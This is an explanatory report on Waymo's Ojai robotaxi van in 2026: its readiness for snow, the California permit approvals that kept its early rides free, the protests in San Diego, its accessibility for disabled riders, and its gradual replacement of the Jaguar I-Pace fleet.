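Denver should have been the first big public test in snow, but Metzger wrote in the Denver newspaper Westword in early 2026 that the city was having its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. The Ojais there had driven in hardly any snow. Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026) reported that humans were still sitting in the driver's seats at the time. Waymo told the station that it had years of experience with snow and that data from snowier cities that season would help the whole fleet.

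That is a reasonable argument for training the software, since ice in Michigan behaves like ice in Colorado. It is weaker evidence that the service is ready for a Denver winter, because readiness also depends on local hills and ploughing, and on how well Waymo's depot keeps the vans clean and charged in the cold.

Driverless operation in Denver began in the summer. Chuang reported that by 21 August, dozens of Ojais had been driving around the city for more than a month, sometimes carrying employees and often empty. On a test ride that week, Chuang's van stopped at stop signs, waited for pedestrians and parked on the correct side of a "No Parking" sign. Chuang's account is useful because it comes from outside Waymo, but it covers only one August trip with a Waymo employee on board.

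The first public riders in Denver followed in September. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) described months of preparation on local streets but did not mention snow. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets fewer than five. TNW also reported that Waymo had not said whether its cars would drive in snow. Waymo did say that they come to a safe stop when conditions get bad enough.

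By February, Waymo had built the sixth-generation Driver with sensible features for winter and had tested it in snow, but it had not shown that the system could carry passengers through a snowy week with nobody at the wheel. Electrek's claim that month that the Driver "solves" the weather problem was premature.

The most useful evidence would be the number of driverless miles on snow-covered roads and the share of winter hours when the service stayed open. The second figure matters because a company can keep its safety record clean by closing whenever it snows. That might be the right policy, but it would leave riders in cities like Denver without the service on snowy days.

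Waymo may have to be more specific about its weather limits in Europe, where it plans to open in Munich by late 2027. TNW pointed out that under EU rules, a driving system's weather limits are part of its official approval, so a regulator would have to sign off on the winter conditions in which Waymo's cars can drive there.

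## Who had to approve the rides, and why were the first ones free?

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies before it could charge for rides in the Ojai, and it had only one when public rides began in June 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had cleared the van for driverless use on public roads the previous November. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, did not let Waymo charge for Ojai rides until 14 August. Until then, Waymo could offer only free Ojai rides in California. This explains why the rides were free in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but not why they were also free in Phoenix, since Arizona has no similar rule.

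### Two regulators and four permits

To get a DMV permit, a company must describe where and in what conditions its driverless cars are meant to drive. The DMV issues the permit if it concludes that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The company must apply again before expanding its territory. The DMV can also withdraw part of a permit, as it did in November 2026 when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, according to KTVU. Separate federal standards apply to the vehicle itself.

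The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV and concentrates on how a company looks after its passengers. Its *Application Instructions and Requirements for Permit Holders* (2024) requires a company to get the commission's permission before carrying members of the public, even for free. Employees and contractors do not count as members of the public, so Waymo's staff could ride in driverless Ojais in February without that permission. A driverless service also needs an airport's agreement to pick up or drop off passengers there.

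A company's permit determines whether it may charge for rides. The commission set up two pilot programmes in 2018 for companies still testing and two deployment programmes in 2020 for companies that wanted to sell rides, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

| CPUC permit | Safety driver on board? | Fares? | DMV permit needed first | Waymo received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
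| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing | July 2019 |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing | November 2022 |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment | February 2022 |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment | August 2023 |

By June 2026 Waymo had held the permit in the last row for almost three years and was selling driverless rides in its Jaguars every day. But that permit depends on a Passenger Safety Plan, and Waymo had written its approved plan before the Ojai joined the fleet. A company has to submit a new version if it changes its service in a way that would "materially" affect the plan. Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides until the CPUC approved that new version.

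The free Ojai rides in California almost certainly took place under the driverless pilot permit. That permit bars fares, and Waymo noted in its January filing that the DMV had approved the van for driverless testing as well as deployment. A driverless pilot also requires a safety plan, but the company submits it only for the staff's information, so Waymo did not have to wait for the plan to be approved before offering public rides.

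### What a Passenger Safety Plan must contain

The plan must cover eight topics, listed here with some of the examples from the CPUC's guidance:

- the risks of riding without a driver, such as a crash, an assault or a passenger having a heart attack
- the added risks of riding with strangers, if the company offers shared rides
- dangers outside the car, such as a fire or someone trying to break in
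- how passengers learn about the technology and the safety procedures
- how they find the right car, get in and get out safely
- how they reach the company during a ride, and how long it takes to answer
- how the company handles and stores comments and complaints
- how all these measures work for passengers with disabilities

The CPUC requires companies to cover these topics but only encourages them to include screenshots, photographs and real cases from their test rides. It also wants them to explain how their measures would work with a larger fleet, since a support team that can answer calls from 100 cars may struggle with 1,000.

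Most of Waymo's January 2026 plan applies equally to the Jaguar and the Ojai. Besides describing the new van, Waymo added a screen prompt for passengers who need help urgently and described a team that runs exercises to prepare for emergencies. It removed a section on health protocols.

The commission's approval of a plan means only that its staff found the plan covers what the rules require. In August, they found Waymo's plan "complete relative to the requirements". They did not ride in the van or measure how quickly Waymo's support staff answered.

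### Nine months between the two approvals

The DMV approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025, along with a much larger territory that included San Diego and Sacramento. On 28 January 2026, Waymo sent the CPUC its new plan with Advice Letter 0004. An advice letter is a formal request to the commission, and its tier determines who decides. The commissioners vote on a Tier 3 letter, which a company needs for its first driverless deployment permit. Waymo's letter was Tier 2, so staff could approve it if they found it fitted within decisions the commissioners had already made.

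By late February, staff had suspended the letter until 27 June for further review. According to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026), suspensions are common and don't affect a company's existing permits. Staff can also decide before the deadline.

On 1 May, staff asked Waymo for more information on two subjects, one of which was how it enforced the ban on children riding alone. Several branches of the Service Employees International Union had filed a complaint on 27 March accusing Waymo of carrying unaccompanied minors, in breach of the commission's rules and its own safety plan. They asked the commission to fine Waymo and suspend its permit until it complied, according to the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Setting Prehearing Conference* (2026). Staff did not say that the complaint had prompted their request, but the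 request came only five weeks after it.

The other subject was how Waymo protected riders when its service broke down on a large scale. Waymo cars had stopped in the streets during power failures in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) had answered a commission judge's questions about the stoppages in January, in a separate proceeding on industry-wide rules.

Waymo replied to the staff on 15 May with a supplement, Advice Letter 0004-A. It described age checks when people open an account, ways of detecting children in the car and penalties for customers who break the rules. It also described Waymo's response teams for breakdowns, the changes it makes to its operations and what it tells riders. Staff allowed ten days for protests instead of the usual twenty. The deadline was 28 May, the day Waymo announced the free rides, which may well be a coincidence. Eight supporters wrote in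 and nobody protested.

Staff still had not decided by 27 June, and they extended the suspension to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). They approved the letter on 14 August. The approval took effect that day and covered both the Jaguar and the Ojai. Five days later, Waymo opened the Ojai to all its riders in the three launch cities.

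The supplement satisfied the staff but did not settle the union's complaint. Staff wanted to know whether Waymo had described its procedures for keeping children out, while the union alleged that children were riding anyway. On 28 July the judge in the union's case was still taking arguments on Waymo's request to dismiss it (Goldberg, 2026, *Email Ruling Granting Waymo LLC the Opportunity to Reply*).

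#### Why it took so long

Waymo's two previous updates had gone through much faster, as the dates in the CPUC's approval letter show.

| Advice letter | DMV approval | Waymo filed | CPUC approved | Days from DMV approval to filing | Days from filing to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0002 (Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula) | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 8 | 42 |
| 0003 (San José, more of the Peninsula) | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 | 54 |
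| 0004 (Ojai, much larger territory) | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 68 | 198 |

If the fourth letter had taken 54 days like the third, the CPUC would have approved it on 23 March, and Waymo could have charged for the Ojai from the first public ride. But Waymo asked for more this time, with a new vehicle and 18 counties in one letter. The power failures and the union's complaint also gave staff new reasons to look closely.

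Waymo also contributed to the delay by taking nearly ten weeks after the DMV's approval to file its update. It had filed earlier updates within nine days of approval. If it had filed in nine days again, a review of the same length would have ended on 16 June, around the time the free rides were starting.

### San Diego's protests

The only formal opposition came from San Diego, one of the places Waymo wanted to add. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis. On 15 January, 13 days before Waymo filed its letter, the MTS board voted 12–1 to oppose the expansion of driverless services without local oversight, as the Times of San Diego (2026) reported. The board also decided to protest to both state agencies.

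In its protest to the CPUC, MTS warned that stalled Waymo cars could block streets or trolley tracks and delay public transport, including its service for disabled passengers. It gave the San Francisco power failures as an example. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services come to their communities.

The MTS taxicab advisory committee filed its own protest, mostly about jobs and small businesses. It said taxis already faced more local regulation than app-based ride services, and that adding driverless cars without local rules would widen the gap. The committee's chair, Sean Elo-Rivera, told 10News that companies should not be free to "quietly replace people with machines" to earn more. The City of San Diego's *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026) presents the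 same position as "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy" rather than hostile to technology.

In a reply dated 24 February, Waymo (2026) argued that the protests were not valid under the commission's procedures. It did not try to show that taxi drivers would keep their jobs or that its cars would never block a trolley. Opponents can protest an advice letter on six grounds, which include faulty notice, a breach of the law and material errors or omissions, but they cannot object to a policy the commission has already adopted.

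Waymo had a strong precedent on local control. San Francisco had once asked the commission to limit driverless services to trials run jointly with local authorities. The commission refused in its 2020 decision because this would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities a veto. Waymo also pointed out that no other local agency had protested in the new territory, which included Oakland, Sacramento, Long Beach and Anaheim. It counted 29 letters of support, many from business and disability groups.

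Staff, whose task was only to check the safety plan, agreed with Waymo and set both protests aside. They said that the DMV was responsible for driving safety, and that taxi competition and local control should be addressed in the commission's rulemaking on driverless services, which began in August 2025.

The staff applied the rules fairly on jobs and local control, since they cannot overturn a decision of the commissioners. The protesters' worries may still be justified, because the staff never considered whether Waymo would put San Diego's taxi drivers out of work.

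The argument about trolleys deserved more attention, and MTS could have made it more effectively. In its guidance on safety plans, the CPUC suggests that companies describe how their cars would interact with light rail and transit lanes. MTS could have argued that Waymo's plan didn't adequately address San Diego's trolleys, which might have counted as a material omission. Instead, it argued against Waymo's service in general, so Waymo could reply that neither protester had disputed the quality of the plan. Even a narrower protest might have failed, because the guidance on railways is optional.

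MTS may have had some indirect influence. In May, staff asked Waymo about large breakdowns, the subject of MTS's first complaint. But they asked about the safety of Waymo's riders, not about passengers on a trolley stuck behind a Waymo. Neither protest kept the service out of San Diego, where Waymo carried its first public riders in September.

### Arizona asks for much less

Starting a driverless service is easier in Arizona than in California, where the DMV reviews an application before it issues a permit. Under a 2021 Arizona law, a company may run cars with nobody at the wheel once it has given the state two documents. One is a plan that tells police and other emergency workers how to deal with the cars. The other is the company's own written statement that the cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic laws and reach a safe state if the driving system fails.

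Arizona also has no equivalent of California's separate pilot and deployment permits. A driverless service that sells rides follows the state's ordinary rules for taxis or for app-based companies such as Uber, except the rules about human drivers. Waymo has had an Arizona permit as an app-based ride company since 2018. It was already charging for Jaguar rides in Phoenix and does not appear to have needed new approval to charge for rides in a different model.

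### Feedback or permission?

Waymo's stated reason for the offer, in *Welcoming riders in the Ojai* (2026), was to collect "valuable feedback on this novel experience".

Others attributed the free rides to the missing approval. On 1 June, newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (2026) reported that the rides were not meant to attract customers and noted that the CPUC had not yet authorised fares for the van. In July, Ars Technica attributed Californians' free rides to a "regulatory quirk" and thought the rides might stay free until the end of September or longer.

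In California, the legal limit on charging explains the free rides better than Waymo's wish for feedback does. Waymo could not legally have charged for the Ojai in June, and it knew this, because it had written in January that the van would join its paid service once the CPUC approved the letter. Nor did it need free rides to get feedback, since it was still collecting opinions from paying customers in its Jaguars.

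Waymo probably offered public rides before it could charge for them because it wanted feedback. It could have kept the van for employees until August, but by inviting a limited number of volunteers, it could find faults before the van reached all its customers. Waymo had done something similar in San Francisco in 2021, when its first Trusted Testers rode with a safety driver on board. Those rides also had to be free, because the only CPUC permit Waymo held then was for a drivered pilot.

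The free rides also cost Waymo little because the fleet was small. In May, Waymo was giving about 500,000 rides a week with roughly 4,000 vehicles, or 125 rides per vehicle. At that rate, 100 Ojais would provide 12,500 rides a week, and Waymo would give up about $250,000 a week at an assumed average fare of $20. With 1,000 vans, it would give up $2.5 million a week, so it had good reason to wait for permission to charge before putting many more into service in California.

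The free rides in Phoenix are harder to explain, because Waymo seems to have been allowed to charge there from the start. Waymo has given no separate reason for them, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, it wanted one simple offer for all three cities. Charging Phoenix riders to test a van that Californians were testing for free would have been awkward, and a few dozen vehicles would have brought in little money.

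The date of the wider opening supports this view. Waymo opened the Ojai to every rider in all three cities on 19 August, five days after the CPUC's decision. That decision had no legal force in Arizona, and Waymo could probably have opened the Ojai to every Phoenix rider weeks earlier, so it appears to have timed the Phoenix launch to match California's.

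## Can disabled riders use the Ojai?

Many disabled people can ride in the Ojai, but people who must stay in their wheelchairs cannot. The van has braille, spoken announcements, on-screen text and a low, flat floor. Waymo lists no ramp, no lift and no equipment for securing an occupied wheelchair, and it directs people who need those things to vans and taxis with human drivers.

### Blind and low-vision riders

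A blind rider has to find the van without a driver's help. The Waymo app gives turn-by-turn walking directions through sound and vibration, and a compass shows the direction and distance to the van. Once the van has stopped at the pickup point, the rider can make it play a melody or honk, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Waymo limits how often the horn can sound to avoid disturbing bystanders. If the rider still can't find the van, Rider Support staff can look through its cameras, give directions by phone and delay its departure.

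The app works with screen readers, which read a phone's text aloud. Waymo told the California regulator that it regularly tests the app with TalkBack on Android phones and VoiceOver on iPhones.

The Ojai has "embedded braille", but Waymo did not specify in its launch post which controls have it. That matters because most of the cabin's functions are on flat touchscreens, which a blind person cannot operate by feel. The most practical alternative is the phone app, which also has the main trip controls. Gemini is less help because a rider has to press an icon on the touchscreen before speaking to it.

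Riders can choose how much information they get during the trip. The most detailed of three settings, Descriptive, adds explanations such as why the van is giving way. These can help blind passengers, who feel the van brake but can't see the pedestrian it stopped for. After the trip, the app can give walking directions from the drop-off point to the final destination.

For people with guide dogs, the biggest advantage may be that there is no driver to refuse them. US law entitles them to bring their dogs, but many Uber and Lyft drivers turn them away. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) cites an online survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73% of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips. Waymo accepts service animals without notice or paperwork and allows extra time for boarding.

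Blind people want this technology more than others do but are less satisfied with it so far. In a June 2026 report by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Kagan-Kans cites, 47% of blind and low-vision respondents called the development of autonomous vehicles "extremely important", against 12% of sighted people. Of those who had ridden in one, 49% of blind and low-vision people called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of non-disabled people. The Ojai had only just begun public rides when the report came out, so these figures almost certainly describe older vehicles. Waymo has not published a comparable result for the Ojai, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its braille and new screens have narrowed the gap.

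### Deaf and hard-of-hearing riders

The Ojai's screens show the text of all spoken trip updates and display a message if Rider Support needs to call. The warning about an approaching cyclist also appears on the screen and sounds in the cabin. Deaf riders can contact Rider Support by chat or email.

These features work better on a normal trip than when something unexpected happens. Staff sometimes talk to passengers through the speakers, for instance about an unfastened seat belt, and a deaf passenger cannot learn what they are saying from a message that only announces the call. Chat runs through the Waymo app, so a deaf passenger who did not book the ride may have to rely on the person who did.

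### Riders who walk with difficulty

The Ojai should be easier to use than the Jaguar for many people who use a cane, tire quickly or have stiff joints. Smart Cities Dive noted that it has a low step and a flat floor. Its wide doors are powered, so riders don't have to pull a heavy door while keeping their balance, and they can hold a handle in the seat as they sit down or stand up.

Waymo's launch post gives no measurements for the step or the door opening, which a rider who can lift a foot only a few inches would need to know. How high the rider has to step also depends on where the van stops, because the step is lower from a raised kerb than from the road.

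A "minimize walking" setting makes the vehicle much more likely to stop on the rider's side of the street, even if this lengthens the drive. Waymo warns that riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. If the walk will be long, the app shows a notice before they book.

The Ojai has no staff on board to offer an arm or carry a bag. Riders who need that help can order one of Waymo's human-driven accessible vans, even if they do not use a wheelchair.

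### Why an occupied wheelchair cannot go on board

Waymo spokesperson Matthew Walsh told a District of Columbia council hearing in July 2026 that the company had not found an electric vehicle that was "fully wheelchair-accessible" and could also carry its self-driving equipment, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. So Waymo does not regard the Ojai as wheelchair-accessible.

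Besides a flat floor and a wide door, a passenger who stays in a wheelchair needs a way up to the floor, enough headroom, and something to hold the chair in place if the van brakes hard. Companies that convert ordinary minivans usually lower the floor, which makes the ramp less steep and adds headroom. Electric vehicles generally have their batteries in the floor, and Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026) identifies these batteries as an obstacle to ramps. If a floor is 12 inches above the pavement, a ramp that rises one inch for every six must be six feet long. A ramp of that length is hard to fit inside a compact van and needs a lot of clear space at the kerb.

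An accessible taxi also depends on its driver to unfold the ramp and fasten the straps. A robotaxi would need an attendant or a machine that does this reliably. United Spinal, which represents wheelchair users, has asked the US Department of Transportation for research into safe boarding, securement and the size of pickup areas. It also complained that accessible autonomous vehicles are "not even on the drawing boards" of the major companies.

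The engineering problem is real, but Waymo's explanation for not having solved it is weaker than it sounds. Walsh told the council that Waymo is a technology company that does not develop or manufacture its own vehicles. That fairly describes its position with the Jaguar, which it bought as a finished product, but Zeekr makes the Ojai for Waymo alone. Waymo got the floor and doorway it wanted for its passengers, and it could have required wheelchair access too, though this would probably have cost money, taken time and perhaps reduced battery capacity.

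Jonathan Rogers, who runs Washington's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, told NOTUS that the city requires taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets accessible, although they are far smaller than Waymo and do not build vehicles either.

Waymo is typical of its industry. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, found that none of the autonomous-vehicle companies it interviewed planned to design or make a wheelchair-accessible model (*Letter to DOT on Transportation Recommendations*, 2025). Amazon's Zoox vehicle cannot take wheelchairs either. Tesla says it is developing an accessible autonomous vehicle but has given no date. Kagan-Kans estimates that designing and building an accessible vehicle would take a few years even if the companies started now.

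### What Waymo offers instead

Waymo arranges rides in conventional accessible vans with human drivers, who work for partner companies. The drivers help passengers in and out and secure their wheelchairs, but they cannot leave the vehicle for long, for example to check someone in at a hospital.

The booking method depends on the city, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can switch on an accessibility setting and order a van in the app. In Phoenix they have to call Rider Support, which orders the van. In Las Vegas, Waymo gives them the phone numbers of three taxi companies. The page has no instructions for Denver or San Diego, which Waymo also serves.

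Waymo gives no waiting times for these vans, so wheelchair users can't tell beforehand how the wait compares with that for a robotaxi. Kelsey Brickl, a disability advocate who uses a powered wheelchair, told Streetsblog that contracted rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. The few available trip figures are too old to show how the service performs now. In one reporting period, Waymo reported 11 wheelchair-van trips in San Francisco, along with 1,518 trips with accessibility features switched on. The 11 trips could reflect low demand, poor availability or riders not knowing the service existed.

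A phone number may not be enough, because an accessible taxi that Waymo recommends might still be unable to carry a particular wheelchair. Brickl's weighs 388 pounds and does not fold. Corbin Girnus reports in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (2026) that, for Brickl's planned trip from Las Vegas airport to the Strip, one company quoted $373 each way and another could not take a chair over 300 pounds.

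#### Taking a folded wheelchair

Riders who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat can probably bring a folding wheelchair in the Ojai. Waymo's *Trunk capacity*, a help page that predates the van, limits folded wheelchairs to 42 by 12.5 by 36 inches. A chair of that size should still fit, since Lee and Jetha got more luggage into the Ojai's trunk than into the Jaguar's. Waymo does not appear to have published a wheelchair measurement for the Ojai, so riders with large folding chairs may want to check first.

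Loading a wheelchair may be harder than finding room for it. A person travelling alone has to fold the chair, lift it into the trunk and then get to a seat without it. Many people who can transfer to a car seat cannot do that. A companion can help, but a rider who needs one loses much of the independence that Waymo advertises.

### What US law requires

The main federal law, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), generally prohibits transport companies from refusing service animals, refusing to stow mobility aids or charging disabled people extra. But it does not require any company to buy accessible automobiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies*.

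Uber and Lyft have argued that the relevant part of the Act does not cover them, partly because they own no property open to the public. At least one court has agreed that a "place of public accommodation" must be a physical place such as an office. The Congressional Research Service notes that such companies may instead count as transportation services, with much the same duties. Waymo would find it harder to dispute coverage, because it runs the cars itself and does not just connect passengers with independent drivers.

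The ADA is stricter about vans than automobiles, which could matter for the Ojai. A company whose main business is transporting people must make a new van with fewer than eight seats accessible, unless it can prove that disabled people get equivalent service. Under federal regulations, equivalence depends on response times, fares, service areas and operating hours, among other things. Calling the Ojai a "minivan" doesn't determine whether it is legally a van or an automobile. If a court decided it was a van, Waymo would have to show that its human-driven alternative was as good as the robotaxi, and the missing waiting times would become important evidence.

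Waymo may also have to help riders with folding wheelchairs, but no court has decided whether it must send someone to do so. The Justice Department, which is suing Uber for $125 million on behalf of disabled passengers, says the ADA requires Uber to assist riders with stowable wheelchairs. Waymo's remote staff cannot lift a chair into the trunk as an Uber driver can.

#### California's rules

California does not require robotaxis to carry riders who stay in their wheelchairs. Riggs and Pande point out that the state's utilities commission set no specific accessibility standards in its 2020 decision on paid rides and left accessibility to each company's Passenger Safety Plan. This allowed the commission's staff to approve a plan for a van that some wheelchair users cannot board.

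The commission's 2020 rules required quarterly reports on the availability and number of wheelchair-accessible rides, according to CleanTechnica's *Robotaxis Can Now Collect Cash Money From Passengers In California* (2020). The commission changed its reporting requirements in 2024. A count of completed trips is a poor measure of access without waiting times and the number of requests and cancellations.

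Companies such as Uber and Lyft collect ten cents per trip in California to fund on-demand rides for people whose wheelchairs do not fold. The California Public Utilities Commission puts robotaxi services in a different category, so the fee does not appear to apply to Waymo. Waymo provides millions of rides a quarter in the state, and the fee would raise $100,000 for every million.

Proposed state rules may not change much for disabled riders. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would require a company to update its safety plan whenever it adds a new vehicle model. It also covers airports, permits and exemptions but has no section on wheelchair access.

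#### The challenge in Nevada

Nevada's law is more direct. It requires a robotaxi company that has no accessible vehicle to refer the passenger to an accessible alternative, but only "if available", which leaves a large gap. Nevada's transportation authority approved up to 1,000 Waymo vehicles in August 2026. Within days, Brickl petitioned the authority to halt the rollout until Waymo explained how it would serve wheelchair users.

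The authority told Girnus that someone outside the case could challenge its decision only in court. Brickl replied that this was unrealistic for a person with severe disabilities. Waymo promised to comply with the law, and its list of Las Vegas taxi companies may be enough to do so. But under this wording, Waymo could comply even on a night when none of those companies had a suitable van.

### Who supports Waymo, and who wants more

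Waymo has consulted disability groups since at least 2022, when it set up its Accessibility Network with 13 founding members to advise on products and services, according to Waymo (2022). Its January 2026 safety plan lists many organisations it works with, including the National Federation of the Blind, LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and United Spinal's Bay Area group. Waymo has not explained which of the Ojai's features came from their advice.

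Several of these groups then supported Waymo's application to the California commission, including the National Federation of the Blind of California, LightHouse and the Integrated Community Collaborative, which helps families of people with disabilities. The Foundation Fighting Blindness also wrote in support. The spinal-injury and independent-living groups in Waymo's plan were not among the named supporters, but they did not protest either. The letters supported a larger Waymo service as well as the new vehicle, so they are not reviews of the Ojai.

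Some of the supporters may have financial ties to Waymo, but the public record is incomplete. Waymo told the commission that it helps nonprofits through event sponsorships, charitable support and free or cheaper rides, but did not name the recipients. Waymo's feature *Driving independence for people with disabilities in LA* describes the Integrated Community Collaborative as funded by grants and donations, which does not establish that Waymo was a donor. Blind people also have an obvious reason to want driverless taxis, whether or not Waymo sponsors their events.

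Groups that speak for wheelchair users mostly want robotaxis too, but with conditions. The National Council on Independent Living, which is run by disabled people, welcomed Waymo's plans for Washington in *NCIL Welcomes Waymo to Washington, DC* and called for accessibility from the start. In Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland*, the group's Tom Stenson said accessible options must be "a guarantee, not just a PR talking point". The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund rejects separate services as a lasting answer, arguing in August 2025 remarks that "separate is neither cheaper nor equal" (DREDF, 2025).

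They mainly fear that robotaxis will weaken existing accessible services. Washington let Uber and Lyft in without requiring accessible vehicles, and wheelchair users there told Kagan-Kans that their transport has got worse over the past decade. Taxis still provide about 96% of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, more than 166,000 in 2025, according to Rogers. If robotaxis take enough ordinary fares from taxi companies, those companies may have less money to keep accessible vans on the road, so wheelchair users could lose reliable rides even as blind passengers gain them.

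This dispute has begun to affect where Waymo can operate. A Minnesota bill that Waymo supported failed in committee after lawmakers could not agree on amendments, including one on wheelchair access, according to Wheelchair Travel's *News Roundup*. Washington's council put off until 2027 a decision on a bill that would allow up to 200 autonomous vehicles per company without requiring any to be wheelchair-accessible.

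## Is the Ojai replacing the Jaguar I-Pace?

The Ojai has replaced the Jaguar I-Pace as the vehicle Waymo buys, but most Waymo robotaxis are still Jaguars. In September 2026, roughly one in ten was an Ojai. That month Waymo launched service in a new city with Jaguars, and it does not appear to have said when it will retire them.

### Why Waymo needed another vehicle

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in December 2024, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). After that, Waymo could use only the cars it had already bought. In May 2025 it had about 1,500 robotaxis and planned to equip over 2,000 more Jaguars by the end of 2026, which would bring the total to at least 3,500.

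Waymo has not published how many Jaguars still lack their sensors, but there are probably few. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation Driver in June 2026. That is more than 3,500, so Waymo had probably converted most of its stock by the summer. The recall may include test cars that never carry passengers, so it only approximates the number of Jaguars in commercial service.

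Most of these cars have not been in service for long. If Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026, about 60% of them joined the fleet in those thirteen months. But a robotaxi wears out much faster than a private car. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It had at least 2,100 vehicles in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg's city-by-city figures, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). That makes up to 16,000 miles per vehicle in three months, or about 63,000 a year, roughly five times what a typical American car covers.

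At that rate, a Jaguar would pass 190,000 miles after three years, so Waymo would have needed a new model soon even without expanding. Parts for a discontinued car also tend to get harder to find, although Waymo could take some from the Jaguars it scraps.

### From 100 vans to several hundred

Waymo began the free rides with about 100 Ojais. When it opened the van to all riders in the three launch cities on 19 August, it had about 300 in its commercial fleet, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). It had added about 17 a week over twelve weeks.

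On 1 September Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Denver and San Diego were the first markets where it used only Ojais, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown*. Bloomberg lists only "dozens" of vehicles in each of those two cities. That probably means 24 to 50, because the same list places cities with "dozens" below Orlando and Houston, which have more than 50 each. The August count probably left out the Denver and San Diego vans because they were not yet carrying the public. If so, Waymo had about 350 to 400 Ojais in service on 1 September.

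Axios reported that the new cities took Waymo's whole commercial fleet past 4,000 vehicles. Herger added up Bloomberg's list and got at least 3,800. The figures are compatible, since most of the numbers in the list are minimums.

Waymo does not appear to have published an Ojai count since August, so any later figure is an estimate. In October, Herger estimated the whole fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. If all 3,871 recalled Jaguars were still in service, a fleet of 4,500 would have included about 630 Ojais.

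| Date in 2026 | Ojais in service | Whole commercial fleet | Ojai share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | about 100 | about 4,000 | 2.5% |
| 19 August | about 300 | about 4,000 | 7.5% |
| 1 September | 350–400 (estimate) | just over 4,000 | 9–10% |
| Mid-October | 350–630 (estimate) | 4,000–4,500 | 8–14% |

The October estimate would be too low if Waymo had retired some Jaguars without announcing it, because Ojais would then make up more of the total. The estimate is also a poor guide to early December, when Waymo may have had many more vans on the road.

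The share of Ojais was much higher in a count at one San Francisco depot. *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (Herger, 2026) reports about 98 Jaguars and 102 Ojais there on the afternoon of 7 October, the first time Ojais had outnumbered Jaguars at the depot. The share across the city could be different, since the count includes only vehicles parked at one depot at one moment. Some of the vans may also have been new arrivals not yet in service. But 102 vans at one depot is a third of the national count from August, so Waymo had probably received many more since then.

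#### Has Las Vegas opened?

Las Vegas was the other city that Waymo named in May for early Ojai service. Nevada approved Waymo's vehicles in August.

It is less clear when public rides began in Las Vegas, or whether they had begun by December. Bloomberg's list of 1 September covers 14 metropolitan regions in seven states, none of them Nevada. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, counted 15 cities in eight states as of September. Nevada is the obvious candidate for the eighth state, which suggests that public rides had begun in Las Vegas by the end of that month. However, Herger also counted 15 cities without Las Vegas, by separating San José from San Francisco, and Stumpf may have included a state where Waymo was still preparing to open. No published figure shows how many Ojais Waymo has in Las Vegas.

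### Are the Jaguars leaving?

The Ojai has joined the Jaguar in the three launch cities but has not replaced it. Garcia (2026), in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*, described the vans as running alongside the existing Jaguars, and Waymo's app sends riders whichever vehicle is available nearby. Denver and San Diego had no public Jaguar service to replace.

The best evidence against a quick changeover is that Waymo assigned Jaguars to Tampa on the same day it assigned Ojais to Denver and San Diego. Waymo may have moved the Jaguars from other cities or used some of the last ones it had converted. Either way, it evidently still considered the Jaguar good enough to open a new market.

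The choice of cities also makes practical sense. Denver, unlike Tampa, needs a vehicle that can cope with snow. Each new depot also needs fewer kinds of spare parts and less training for its mechanics if it handles only one model. Waymo could therefore gradually gather the Jaguars in warm cities and put Ojais elsewhere, but it has not announced such a plan.

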